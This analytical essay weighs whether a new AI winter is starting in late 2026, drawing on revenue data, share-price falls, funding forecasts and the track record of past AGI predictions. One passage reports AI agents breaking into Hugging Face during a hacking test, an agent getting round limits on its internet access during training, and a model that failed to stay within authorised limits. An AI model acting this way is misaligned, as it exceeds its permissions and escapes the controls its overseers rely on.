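In earlier booms, the methods could not do what researchers had promised. The clearest shortfall in late 2026 is in revenue. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, puts OpenAI's annualised revenue (recent sales projected over a whole year) at $50 billion at the end of November. That was nearly 20 percent below the company's target for the quarter and about the same as two months earlier. OpenAI has signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, which equals fifteen years of revenue at that rate.

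Outsiders cannot easily check AI companies' revenue figures. In late September, Axios put OpenAI's recurring revenue near $70 billion, whereas Reuters' *OpenAI trails internal fourth-quarter revenue targets, WSJ reports* gives $50 billion for the same month. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They may have used different measures, or one may have been wrong. OpenAI is also only one part of the industry. A source told Reuters in August that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

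Business use of AI is growing more slowly than investment in it. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis (2026) reports in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, based on the same Census question throughout. McKinsey (2026) found in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37 percent.

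Hendler's second condition was that AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which worked in industry, and turned to problems on which they had made less progress. The field therefore got little credit for its successes. Early in the present boom, the temptation was instead to take credit. BuzzFeed's shares tripled overnight when the media company announced that it would generate content with AI, according to a column in NDTV Profit (2026). A field that takes credit this readily may also get more of the blame when products disappoint. Wilson thinks judging whether Hendler's conditions hold today is partly subjective.

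### Upkeep, hardware and outside shocks

Customers of expert systems had to keep paying specialists to revise the rules. The makers of language models do most of the equivalent work themselves, at high cost. OpenAI's sales surged after it launched GPT-6 in September, then stalled. The Journal's sources attribute the stall largely to the poor debut of its next model, GPT-6.2. If they are right, a company may have to keep producing better models just to keep growing, while rivals cut their prices. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports that businesses are also struggling with the rising cost of using AI, and that Microsoft is selling them cheaper models in response.

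Cheaper general-purpose computers ruined the makers of Lisp machines, who had produced them in small numbers and sold them mainly to research laboratories. Senator thinks today's AI hardware is in a stronger position, because some of the world's richest companies make it and it works alongside other computing equipment. Demand for AI hardware also still exceeds supply in places. Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all’AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026), citing a study by the credit-rating agency Moody's, reports that customers have already reserved almost all the memory chips for AI systems that manufacturers will produce in 2027 and 2028.

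Software that needs less hardware may threaten chipmakers. Investing News Network's *AI Market 2026 Year-End Review* (2026) describes two scares of this kind. Shares in makers of memory chips fell after Google released TurboQuant, a way to run AI models with far less memory, and AI shares fell again in July when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a cheaper model. Demand for chips could still grow if cheaper AI led people to use more of it, as one analyst argued about TurboQuant. If demand did not grow, chipmakers could suffer much as the Lisp-machine companies did, even as AI became cheaper.

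The outside shock of late 2026 was political. In the American midterm elections on 3 November, voters backed many local ballot measures to restrict data centres, and the Democrats made gains that investors expected to bring more regulation. Unlike the supporters of the Mansfield Amendment, who had no particular complaint about AI, these voters were reacting to something the boom had built, so the shock was only partly external. The US Federal Reserve also raised interest rates in 2026, for the first time since 2023. This is a better example of an external cause, because higher rates make borrowing more expensive for everyone.

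The table compares the conditions. The last column is a judgement from this evidence.

| Condition | Before earlier winters | Late 2026 | Present again? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few funders | A few government offices in the 1960s and 1970s; many business customers in the 1980s | Four companies planning about $730 billion, with growing help from lenders | Yes, for data centres |
| Promises ahead of results | Translation, vehicles and expert advice that the methods could not deliver | OpenAI's revenue behind target; few firms see higher profits | Partly: the shortfall is mostly financial |
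| Products costly to maintain | Customers paid specialists to revise rules | Developers pay for new models and computing; customers find AI expensive to use | Partly |
| Specialised hardware undercut | Workstations and personal computers replaced Lisp machines | Cheaper models have hurt share prices, but memory chips are in short supply | Not so far |
| Outside shock | Vietnam-era legislation in the first case, budget cuts in the second | Votes against data centres; higher interest rates | Yes |

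### The fall in share prices

AI shares had fallen sharply several times earlier in 2026 and recovered each time. The Nasdaq composite and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, both reached records on 6 October. Prices then began to slip, and the elections turned the decline into a steep sell-off. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that shares in companies that make chips and networking equipment for data centres fell heavily two days after the vote. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent.

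The selling grew heavier later in the month. Nvidia went through a leadership crisis, and investors worried about how heavily companies were relying on debt to finance their expansion. New American tariff proposals and higher inflation worsened the selling on 25 November, according to CNA's *AI stock rout deepens, with Anthropic hitting $74* (2026). CoreWeave's bonds due in 2031 fell so far that they yielded almost 18 percent a year, which means lenders saw a serious risk that the company would not repay them.

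The economist Paul Krugman wrote on 8 November that shares in the "hyperscalers", the companies that run the largest cloud services, were 27 percent below their peak. That figure depends on which companies he included and how he weighted them, and no news outlet seems to have published one for the same group. It is plausible, but the companies fared very differently. Microsoft's shares were still up about 9 percent for the year in late October, while Oracle's were down 60 percent around 20 November, according to Fakti.bg's *Wall Street Journal* (2026), which summarises an analysis in that newspaper.

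| What fell | How far | When | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' shares | 27 percent below their peak | 8 November | Krugman |
| S&P 500 | 11.6 percent below its record | About 20 November | Fakti.bg |
| Nvidia | 48 percent below its peak for 2026 | About 20 November | Fakti.bg |
| Alphabet | About 35 percent below its mid-year level | 25 November | CNA |
| Philadelphia index of chip companies | More than 43 percent below its June record | 25 November | CNA |
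| Nasdaq-100, an index of the largest Nasdaq companies | Briefly 20 percent below its record | 25 November | CNA |

Prices then recovered some of their losses, but they moved too much within days to be a good guide to what a technology is worth. RTTNews' *Renewed AI Concerns Contribute To Significant Weakness On Wall Street* (2026) gives the S&P 500's close on 4 December as 7,297, about 7 percent below its October record, even after a 1.5 percent drop that day on the news about OpenAI's revenue. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November at $83. The shares fell below $74 on 25 November, then rose more than 60 percent to stand 45 percent above the offering price by 3 December.

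Shares of chip and data-centre companies have crashed, and the market as a whole has fallen less sharply. James Mackintosh of the Wall Street Journal says a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers has burst, but thinks it is too early to say whether a larger AI bubble is also deflating. The December recovery does not settle this. In a later post, summarised in Fraza's *Пол Кругман попередив про ризик рецесії у США через ІІ-бульбашку* (2026), Krugman points out that the dot-com crash also paused before prices fell further.

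### Whether funding has fallen

A market crash becomes a funding winter only if it reduces AI funding for several years. The cuts so far have been small. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* reports that Microsoft lowered its forecast of capital spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion. The company said outside providers had delivered computing capacity late, and it expected spending to speed up again in the first half of 2027. Mint adds that electricity shortages and local opposition have delayed several data-centre projects across the industry. Such delays reduce spending even when companies still want to invest.

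Some companies have found it harder to raise money. Reuters' *OpenAI falling behind internal revenue target* reports that OpenAI is seeking $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after planning to raise at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion. The lower valuation is still above the $852 billion that Reuters reported in March. The Australian data-centre company Firmus pulled back from a planned stock-market listing, according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026).

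Most forecasters still expect higher spending. Moody's estimates that six large AI builders will together spend more than $800 billion in 2026 and could exceed $1 trillion in 2027. Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027* reports that the analyst firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, to increase their spending by 60 percent in 2027. These forecasts partly repeat the companies' announcements, so they would miss a sudden change of plan. Fund managers are more doubtful, and 52 percent of those in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut within six months.

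Spending could also level off without falling. In July, the bank UBS forecast that hyperscalers' spending would grow by 25 percent in 2027 and 6 percent in 2028 (Read, *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). Even this could hurt chipmakers, whose sales depend on how much data-centre owners spend each year. If that spending grows by only 6 percent, growth in chip sales will probably slow too, and share prices based on faster growth can collapse even though nobody has cut spending.

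No funding winter had begun by early December 2026. That was probably too early to see one anyway, because many data centres were already under construction when share prices fell.

### A plateau and a pause

AI capabilities also show no sign of a plateau, at least up to September 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into a Capabilities Index. The best score rose from 150 for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for its GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year. Epoch measured a trend of about 14 points a year since September 2024. GPT-6.2 came out after these readings. Its mixed reception might mean that it improved less than customers hoped, but weak sales of one company's model are not evidence that the whole field has stopped improving.

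Some AI companies paused part of their work in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. Axios (2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that OpenAI then suspended for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic (2026) described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* pausing some riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

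In September, OpenAI announced a broader pause in training its most capable models. The Press Trust of India (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, attributed the pause to an agent that got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI also shelved the October release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests. It has since released GPT-6.2, but this does not show when, or whether, it resumed all the paused training.

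Developers began these pauses in 2026 because their systems could do things that nobody had authorised, whereas in the scenario Drew McDermott imagined in 1984, funders left because the machines did not work. A long pause could still look like a plateau on Epoch's index, since the scores of released models would stop rising.

When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for slower AI development, AI and chip shares fell around the world. Chip shares recovered within about a week, according to Investing News Network. A safety measure can therefore cause a market fall even when demand for AI is strong, and someone looking only at share prices could mistake the fall for disappointment with AI.

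### The case for a bust

Krugman (2026) made the case for a bust in *Will the AI Investment Splurge Last?* on 29 October, before the worst of the selling. He cites a projection by Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that the announced plans would amount to the largest investment boom in American history, relative to the size of the economy. Krugman predicts that this will not happen, because a lack of money and public hostility will force companies to postpone or cancel many of the projects.

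Krugman argues that Google and Microsoft could pay for the early phase of the boom out of the profits of their existing businesses, but that the plans have since grown so large that companies must borrow. Lenders, he says, have begun to doubt that AI will earn enough to repay them. He accepts that AI is a remarkable technology but doubts whether the companies that build it will capture enough of the benefits, since their customers, or rivals with cheaper models, may capture them instead.

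Gartner estimates that data-centre owners would need $8.5 trillion of revenue by 2030 to cover their costs and earn a 12 percent profit, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Bańka AI jak przed krachem w 2008 roku. „NYT” wskazuje zagrożenia*, which relays the New York Times. Forecasts of revenue reach at most $3.6 trillion, and owners would receive less than half of that, or about a fifth of what they need. Both totals are projections several years ahead, and companies could lower the revenue they need by cancelling data centres they have not built.

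However, cancellations could make the problem worse. If falling share prices make it harder to raise money, companies may postpone data centres. Their suppliers would then lose orders, and the suppliers' shares would fall too. According to the column in NDTV Profit, the deals between AI companies will unwind in this way in 2027, funding will dry up, and many smaller firms will disappear. The author also thinks that the surviving AI developers will become something like utilities, and that the businesses that use AI will make most of the profits.

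Krugman adds in his post of 8 November that a burst AI bubble would almost surely cause a recession, and that recovery would be slow. A long recession is the most direct route from a market crash to an AI winter, because governments and companies might cut research budgets however well the technology had performed.

The promise loop explains only part of the present boom. Investment has grown faster than results, as it did in the 1980s, but the results that matter here are profits. According to Rzeczpospolita's summary, the New York Times concludes that serious trouble could follow if the industry grows and makes money more slowly than investors had assumed, even without a spectacular failure of AI.

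### The case against a winter

Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at Purpose Investments, argued in March that this boom differs from the dot-com boom because customers are using the capacity companies build, whereas much of the fibre-optic cable of the 1990s went unused. The cloud companies' results in October supported his argument. Revenue at Microsoft's Azure grew by 48 percent from a year earlier, and sales at Google's cloud business doubled. Amazon's cloud business grew by 37 percent in its latest quarter, its fastest growth in 18 quarters.

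Customers have also shown little sign of leaving. In a PYMNTS survey of 180 technology executives at large American companies, none planned to cut their AI budgets, and 73 percent of the companies expected to raise them over the next year. But the survey took place between May and July, before the market fell. Moody's expects demand to hold up in 2027 and thinks most hyperscalers can take on more debt.

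Strong demand weakens the comparison with expert systems, whose market collapsed in the late 1980s. It does not fully answer Krugman, because some of the demand comes from companies that rely on investors' money. OpenAI makes large operating losses, so if investors stopped funding it, it could not keep buying computing on the scale it has promised. The cloud companies would then lose revenue that now looks like proof of demand. The damage would depend on how much of their growth comes from customers who pay out of their own profits, which the published growth rates do not show.

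The investor and writer Ruchir Sharma accepts that there may be a crash but denies that it would stop AI. The Week quotes his argument in Foreign Affairs that the damage would be "severe but not permanent". He expects AI to keep advancing after the speculation fades, as earlier technological revolutions did. This is persuasive as an argument about the technology, because the models would still exist after a crash, and AI could become cheaper to run if owners had to sell data centres at low prices.

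The argument is less persuasive when applied to AI research as a whole. Many companies went on using expert systems after 1987, but research still had a winter. Language models could likewise stay in everyday use while investors stop funding the next generation and students choose other subjects. Researchers who moved to companies for access to large computers would be the most exposed, since few universities could offer them anything comparable.

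## What the record implies for forecasts of AI progress

Many forecasts of AI give a date by which machines will match people at most mental work. A long winter could push that date back. To decide how much to allow for a winter, a forecaster can look at how earlier predictions turned out and how often winters have begun.

### Simon and the first boom

The best-known failed forecast is Herbert Simon's from 1960, that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In Communications of the ACM, Thomas Haigh quotes another passage from that year, in which Simon predicted that the technical ability to replace people in every function of an organisation would arrive in "much less than 25 years". Simon expected machines to match the brain's problem-solving within a decade.

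Muehlhauser (2016), who studied early forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a charitable funder, thinks people exaggerate how extreme Simon was. Around his famous sentence, Simon wrote that he expected people to keep a comparative advantage in rough physical work, some kinds of problem-solving and face-to-face services. But even if machines do every task better, people can have a comparative advantage in the tasks where the machines' lead is smallest. Simon was explaining why people would still have jobs, which hardly softens his claim about what machines could do.

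In 1959 the mathematician I.J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half. In 1962 he named 1978, and in 1970 he named 1994, give or take ten years. His central estimate had therefore moved from 20 years away in 1959 to 24 years away in 1970.

Another famous forecast may be a misquotation. In 1970 Life magazine reported Marvin Minsky as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person was three to eight years away. Minsky denied saying it, and a researcher who had spent time with the journalist said many quotations in the article were imaginary or out of context. But Minsky did write in 1967 that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

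Most researchers at the time published no dates. In the earliest survey Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists estimated when computers would show adult human intelligence. About 27 percent said within 20 years, 32 percent 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent more than 50. If the middle group's answers were evenly spread, the median date was about 2014. The typical respondent was far more cautious than Simon but still too optimistic.

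Muehlhauser read histories of the field and traced many predictions to their original sources. He concluded that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that the boom of the 1980s was mainly about expert systems with narrow uses. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated the growth of computing power and had little to do with expert systems. The bust of the late 1980s therefore disappointed customers and funders but refuted few forecasts of human-level AI.

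### Collections of forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster gave a range. Armstrong and Sotala then tested the common joke that AI is always about twenty years away. Of the 62 forecasts they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 they classed as non-expert.

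They also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 forecasts put AI's arrival within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts predict no differently from other people, rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) noticed in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public database had no column for whether someone was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a forecast relied on expert authority, so some people, including Good and Hans Moravec, counted as experts for one prediction and non-experts for another. They accepted the correction, and Armstrong compared the forecasts again, this time by occupation.

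| Forecasters | Share predicting AI in 10 to 25 years | Share predicting it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other people | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

People who chose to work on AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly any mental task, were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years. Although the groups are small, the difference is clear. Those working on AGI may know more about it, but optimists are also more likely to choose such work.

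The sample is narrow as well. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 forecasts in an edited version of the database came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and one series of interviews from 2011 and 2012. People with different contacts might have collected quite different predictions.

Armstrong and Sotala also found that 15 forecasts whose dates had passed looked much like the rest. They took this as a sign that newer forecasts might suffer from the same errors. But human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed had failed. A forecast for 2060 could not yet have failed, so this record can only reveal forecasts that were too early.

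### Forecasts that were too cautious

Checking forecasts against intermediate milestones can reveal predicted dates that were too late. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* reports that progress in writing text and computer code was faster than experts had predicted, while progress in game playing and robotics was slower.

AI Impacts found slight evidence that the experts could tell which areas would progress fastest. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each forecast probability and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50 percent scores 0.25. Shuffling the experts' dates at random among the milestones gave a score of 0.31, which was worse than the score for their real forecasts.

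More recent panels seem to have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, concluded in 2026 that benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. This shows that experts have not always overestimated AI, but not that the panel's dates for AGI are too late, because benchmark results may improve faster than AI's usefulness at work.

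The information theorist Claude Shannon wrote in 1963 that most prophecies are "far too conservative" because people tend to extrapolate in a straight line while technology grows exponentially. Simon's and Good's forecasts, from the same decade, were too optimistic.

These records support wide ranges more than they support moving every date later. Adding twenty years to every prediction would have improved some of the optimistic forecasts of the 1960s but worsened forecasts for text and code after 2016. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found old long-range forecasts in general hard to learn from, partly because many are too vague to score.

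### How often winters begin

The simplest way to estimate the chance of a winter is to assume a constant hazard rate, which is the chance per year that one begins. If n winters began in T years, the estimated rate is n/T. The chance that at least one begins in the next ten years is then

1 − e^(−10n/T)

Two winters have begun in the 70 years since 1956, which gives a 25 percent chance of one beginning in a given decade. That estimate changes if one accepts Haigh's argument that there was no winter in the 1970s, or if one counts only boom years, which makes sense because a winter cannot begin while another is under way. The booms in the usual chronology total 39 years: 18 before 1974, seven in the 1980s and 14 since 2012. Without a winter in the 1970s, the first boom lasts until 1987 and the total is 45 years.

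| Cases counted | Onsets | Years | Chance of a winter starting within ten years | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual chronology, all years | 2 | 70 | 25% | 3% to 64% |
| One winter, all years | 1 | 70 | 13% | 0.4% to 55% |
| Usual chronology, boom years | 2 | 39 | 40% | 6% to 84% |
| One winter, boom years | 1 | 45 | 20% | 0.6% to 71% |

The intervals contain the hazard rates compatible with so few events. For two onsets in 70 years, the lowest rate in the interval would produce two or more winters only 2.5 percent of the time, and the highest would produce two or fewer equally rarely.

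A forecaster takes a base rate from a set of past cases, called a reference class, and choosing a different class can triple the estimate. Forecasters cannot use the data to choose among the classes, because every interval in the table contains all four estimates. Anyone who uses history to estimate a 40 percent chance of a winter has already decided what counts as a winter and which years to include.

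Waiting for more data would not help much. The typical error in a rate based on n events is about 1/√n of the rate, so reducing it to 20 percent requires 25 winters. At two winters every 70 years, that would take 875 years.

Other technologies offer more cases, and roughly half of them are estimated to suffer a bust. But that estimate covers each technology's whole history and mostly concerns falls in expectations, so it can't be used as the probability that AI funding will fall within a decade.

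The calculation also assumes that a boom is equally likely to end in any year. The risk may instead rise as debts and promises build up, or fall as customers come to depend on the product, and two completed booms are too few to tell which.

### Adding a winter to a timeline

Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that a winter halts progress for ten years before some event, such as the arrival of AGI. This makes the mean date of the event 2.5 years later. If the winter only halves the speed of progress for those ten years, it delays the event by five years, and the mean date is 1.25 years later.

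The median, the date by which the event has a 50 percent chance of having happened, depends on how uncertain the original forecast was. The table shows each example first without winters, then with a 25 percent chance of a ten-year halt. All dates within each range are equally likely.

| Original forecast | Shift in the mean | Shift in the median |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2040 | 2.5 years | None |
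| Between 2035 and 2045 | 2.5 years | About 1.7 years |
| Between 2030 and 2050 | 2.5 years | 2.5 years |

If the original date is certain, the event still happens on time in three cases out of four, so the median doesn't change. When the forecast covers a wide range of dates, a delay would push many of the earlier ones past the old median, so the median moves later. Later percentiles move even more. In the widest example, the date by which the event is 90 percent likely moves from 2048 to 2052.

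The chance of a winter coming first also depends on how far away the event is. At a rate of two winters in 70 years, the chance that one begins is 8 percent within three years and 58 percent within 30. The second figure is high enough to move the median date even if the original date were certain. Winters therefore matter much more to a forecast of AGI in 2055 than to a forecast of AGI in 2029.

A funding winter probably would not halt AI progress completely, since AI systems kept improving after 1987. Assuming that progress would continue at half speed is only a guess, but it is closer to what happened then.

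Forecasters who add a delay for a future winter also risk counting winters twice if they extrapolate from the average pace since 1956, which already includes the slow years. There is more reason to add a delay to a forecast based only on the pace since 2012, because that period leaves those years out.

### Counting research instead of years

A winter matters to a forecast because less research gets done, but a forecast based only on the calendar treats every year alike. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, shows how much it can matter whether a forecast counts years or research effort. He asks what chance of AGI would seem reasonable to someone who had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much effort had gone into AI research and that nobody had yet built AGI.

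His starting point is a rule devised by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace for an event whose probability is unknown. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next attempt. If each year since 1956 counts as an attempt, there had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance that all of the next 16 years would fail as well is

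65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

The rule gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by the end of 2036, but it would also have given a 50 percent chance in the first year of research.

Davidson therefore chooses the first-year chance separately. He considers how often scientific fields achieve ambitious goals and how often technologies transform society, and settles on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100. Under his preferred version of the rule, a first-year chance of 1/X becomes 1/(X + n) after n failures. His central value for X is 300, which gives 1/364 for 2021. The chance of AGI by the end of 2036 is then 1 − 363/379, or about 4 percent.

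This method can give strange results when AI is moving quickly. If the six years from 2021 to 2026 count as six more failures, the estimated chance of AGI by 2036 falls to 2.6 percent, because fewer years remain. The estimate is based only on the passage of time, so it leaves out AI's enormous improvement over those six years, when most people who watched the field became more hopeful.

Davidson instead defined an attempt as a given percentage increase in the total research done, or in the computing power used for the largest AI systems. Both were growing quickly in 2021, so he expected many such attempts before 2036. His central estimate rose from 4 percent to 8 percent when he counted research effort, and to 15 percent when he counted computing power. His overall estimate, which also allowed for AGI being impossible, was 8 percent, with a plausible range of 1 to 18 percent.

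If computing power grows more slowly during a winter, a forecast based on computing power gives a winter decade a lower chance of producing AGI than a boom decade, while a forecast based on calendar time gives both the same chance. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing power has a 2 percent chance of producing AGI. If computing power doubles every year during a boom, a decade has ten doublings and about an 18 percent chance. If it doubles every four years during a winter, a decade has two and a half doublings and about a 5 percent chance.

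Averaged over several ways of using computing power, Davidson's estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 was 11 percent if spending on the largest systems grew slowly and 20 percent if it reached $100 billion. On these estimates, a lasting shortage of money could roughly halve the chance of AGI by that date.

All of this depends heavily on the first-year chance, for which there is little direct evidence. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains the method as a sequence of attempts, but research is not a series of lottery draws. Davidson replies that his results depend on the inputs he chose and that a different mathematical framework would not change them much. His method is most useful as a starting point to revise using other evidence, including what AI can already do.

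### Forecasts of a winter

Grunewald (2023), in *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, put the chance of a winter by 2030 at 5 percent, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global investment in AI. Few other winter forecasts give both a probability and a definition. He was replying to William Eden, who thought AI was too unreliable, would soon run short of computing power and would earn too little. Grunewald expected hardware and algorithms to keep improving, and thought people would pay for the products.

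His estimate is lower than the historical rate implies. Two onsets in 70 years would imply a chance of about 18 percent over the period he covered, and one onset about 9 percent. He expected that products people wanted would make this boom safer than earlier ones.

Several readers thought 5 percent was too low for the event Grunewald had defined. One put it above 30 percent and suggested that the dot-com crash would have met the definition, although internet use kept growing. This reader thought an "AI autumn" was more likely, in which investment holds steady while progress slows. In the comments on another copy of *The Prospect of an AI Winter*, Grunewald agreed that investment could fall by half without anything resembling a winter.

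According to his footnotes, corporate investment in AI seems to have fallen by 49 percent from 2014 to 2015, during the present boom. A slightly larger fall would have counted as a winter under his definition, although almost nobody remembers 2015 that way. Requiring investment to stay low for several years would avoid this problem.

According to The Business Times' *The AI frenzy gets a reality check*, the four largest cloud companies are on course for about $700 billion of capital spending in 2026. If that fell by half, they would spend about $350 billion, somewhat less than in 2025, a boom year.

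It is too early to tell whether Grunewald's forecast is right, but investment has risen far above its 2023 level. One of his reasons was that he expected ChatGPT and many similar products to become profitable within a year or two, but OpenAI was still making large losses in late 2026. Investors kept putting in money anyway, so his forecast may still turn out right.

Other warnings have been less precise, and some concern a stall in progress rather than a fall in funding. In *Are We Due for an AI Winter?*, Carchidi (2023) revisited his warning from a year earlier that the American military might be unprepared for a slowdown in AI, and acknowledged that the best systems had changed dramatically since then. Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall* quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, as saying in January 2026 that AI might hit a wall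 and cause a financial crash, though he considered this unlikely.

| Forecast or warning | What it predicts | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grunewald, 2023 | 5 percent chance that annual investment falls by half by 2030 | Open |
| IFLScience's *The AI Winter Is Coming in 2024, a Top Scientist Predicts* | A winter in 2024 | Wrong |
| Marcus (2024), in *First sign of GenAI Winter?* | A fall in early-stage funding may be the first sign of a winter | No winter so far |
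| Bengio, January 2026 | Progress could stall, but probably will not | No sign of a stall up to September |
| NDTV Profit's *The AI Trade is Done* (2026) | Funding dries up in 2027 | Open |

Even a forecast with a clear condition can be hard to score. The NDTV Profit columnist argued in June 2026 that the AI bubble would pop if the stock-market listing of the rocket company SpaceX went badly. The shares did well on their first day and then lost close to half their value in a month. Whether the condition was met depends on whether the listing is judged by the first day or by the later fall.

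The title of a forecasting question can mislead. Grunewald reports that in late 2019, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 58 percent chance that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would end by 2025. The question they answered was whether the newest iPhone in January 2030 would use the same generation of transistors as the newest one in January 2025. Nobody can settle that before 2030, so it is too soon to call the 58 percent a mistake, although Grunewald thought in 2023 that the chance was only a few percent.

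### Two arguments from history

The hazard rates are a better guide to the present AI boom than the common argument that it will fail because past booms did. All past booms have ended by definition, so their ending does not show that the present one will end within any particular period. The hazard rates also count the years in which no winter began.

The argument is weaker still as a forecast of what AI will be able to do. If programs before 1990 had far too little computing power, as Moravec estimated, early attempts at human-level AI would have failed whether the goal was fifty years away or five hundred, so their failure is weak evidence of how far away it was. Similarly, in Davidson's calculation, 64 years without AGI lower the annual chance of achieving it only from 1/300 to 1/364.

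Every boom differs from earlier ones in some respects, so the opposite argument, that this time is different, is not enough to rule out another winter. The boom of 1984 was different too, and it still ended in a winter. Expert systems, unlike the programs of the 1960s, were saving at least one large company money, and many leading researchers were cautious by then. Patrick Winston, who ran MIT's AI laboratory, had warned in 1982 that "romantic expectations" would lead to great disappointment.

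A difference between the current boom and earlier ones should lower the estimated chance of a winter only if it makes one of the causes of earlier busts less likely. Strong demand from paying customers is a plausible example. Suppose that demand this strong is twice as likely in a boom that will last another ten years as in one that will not. Observing it then halves the odds of a winter within ten years. A 25 percent chance, or odds of one to three, falls to odds of one to six, or about 14 percent, and a 40 percent chance falls to 25 percent.

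The factor of two is a guess, since two earlier busts are too few to estimate it from. Heavy borrowing by AI companies might push the odds back up by the same factor. Evidence that AI systems are improving bears directly on when AGI might arrive but only indirectly on funding, because investors can lose money on a technology that works.
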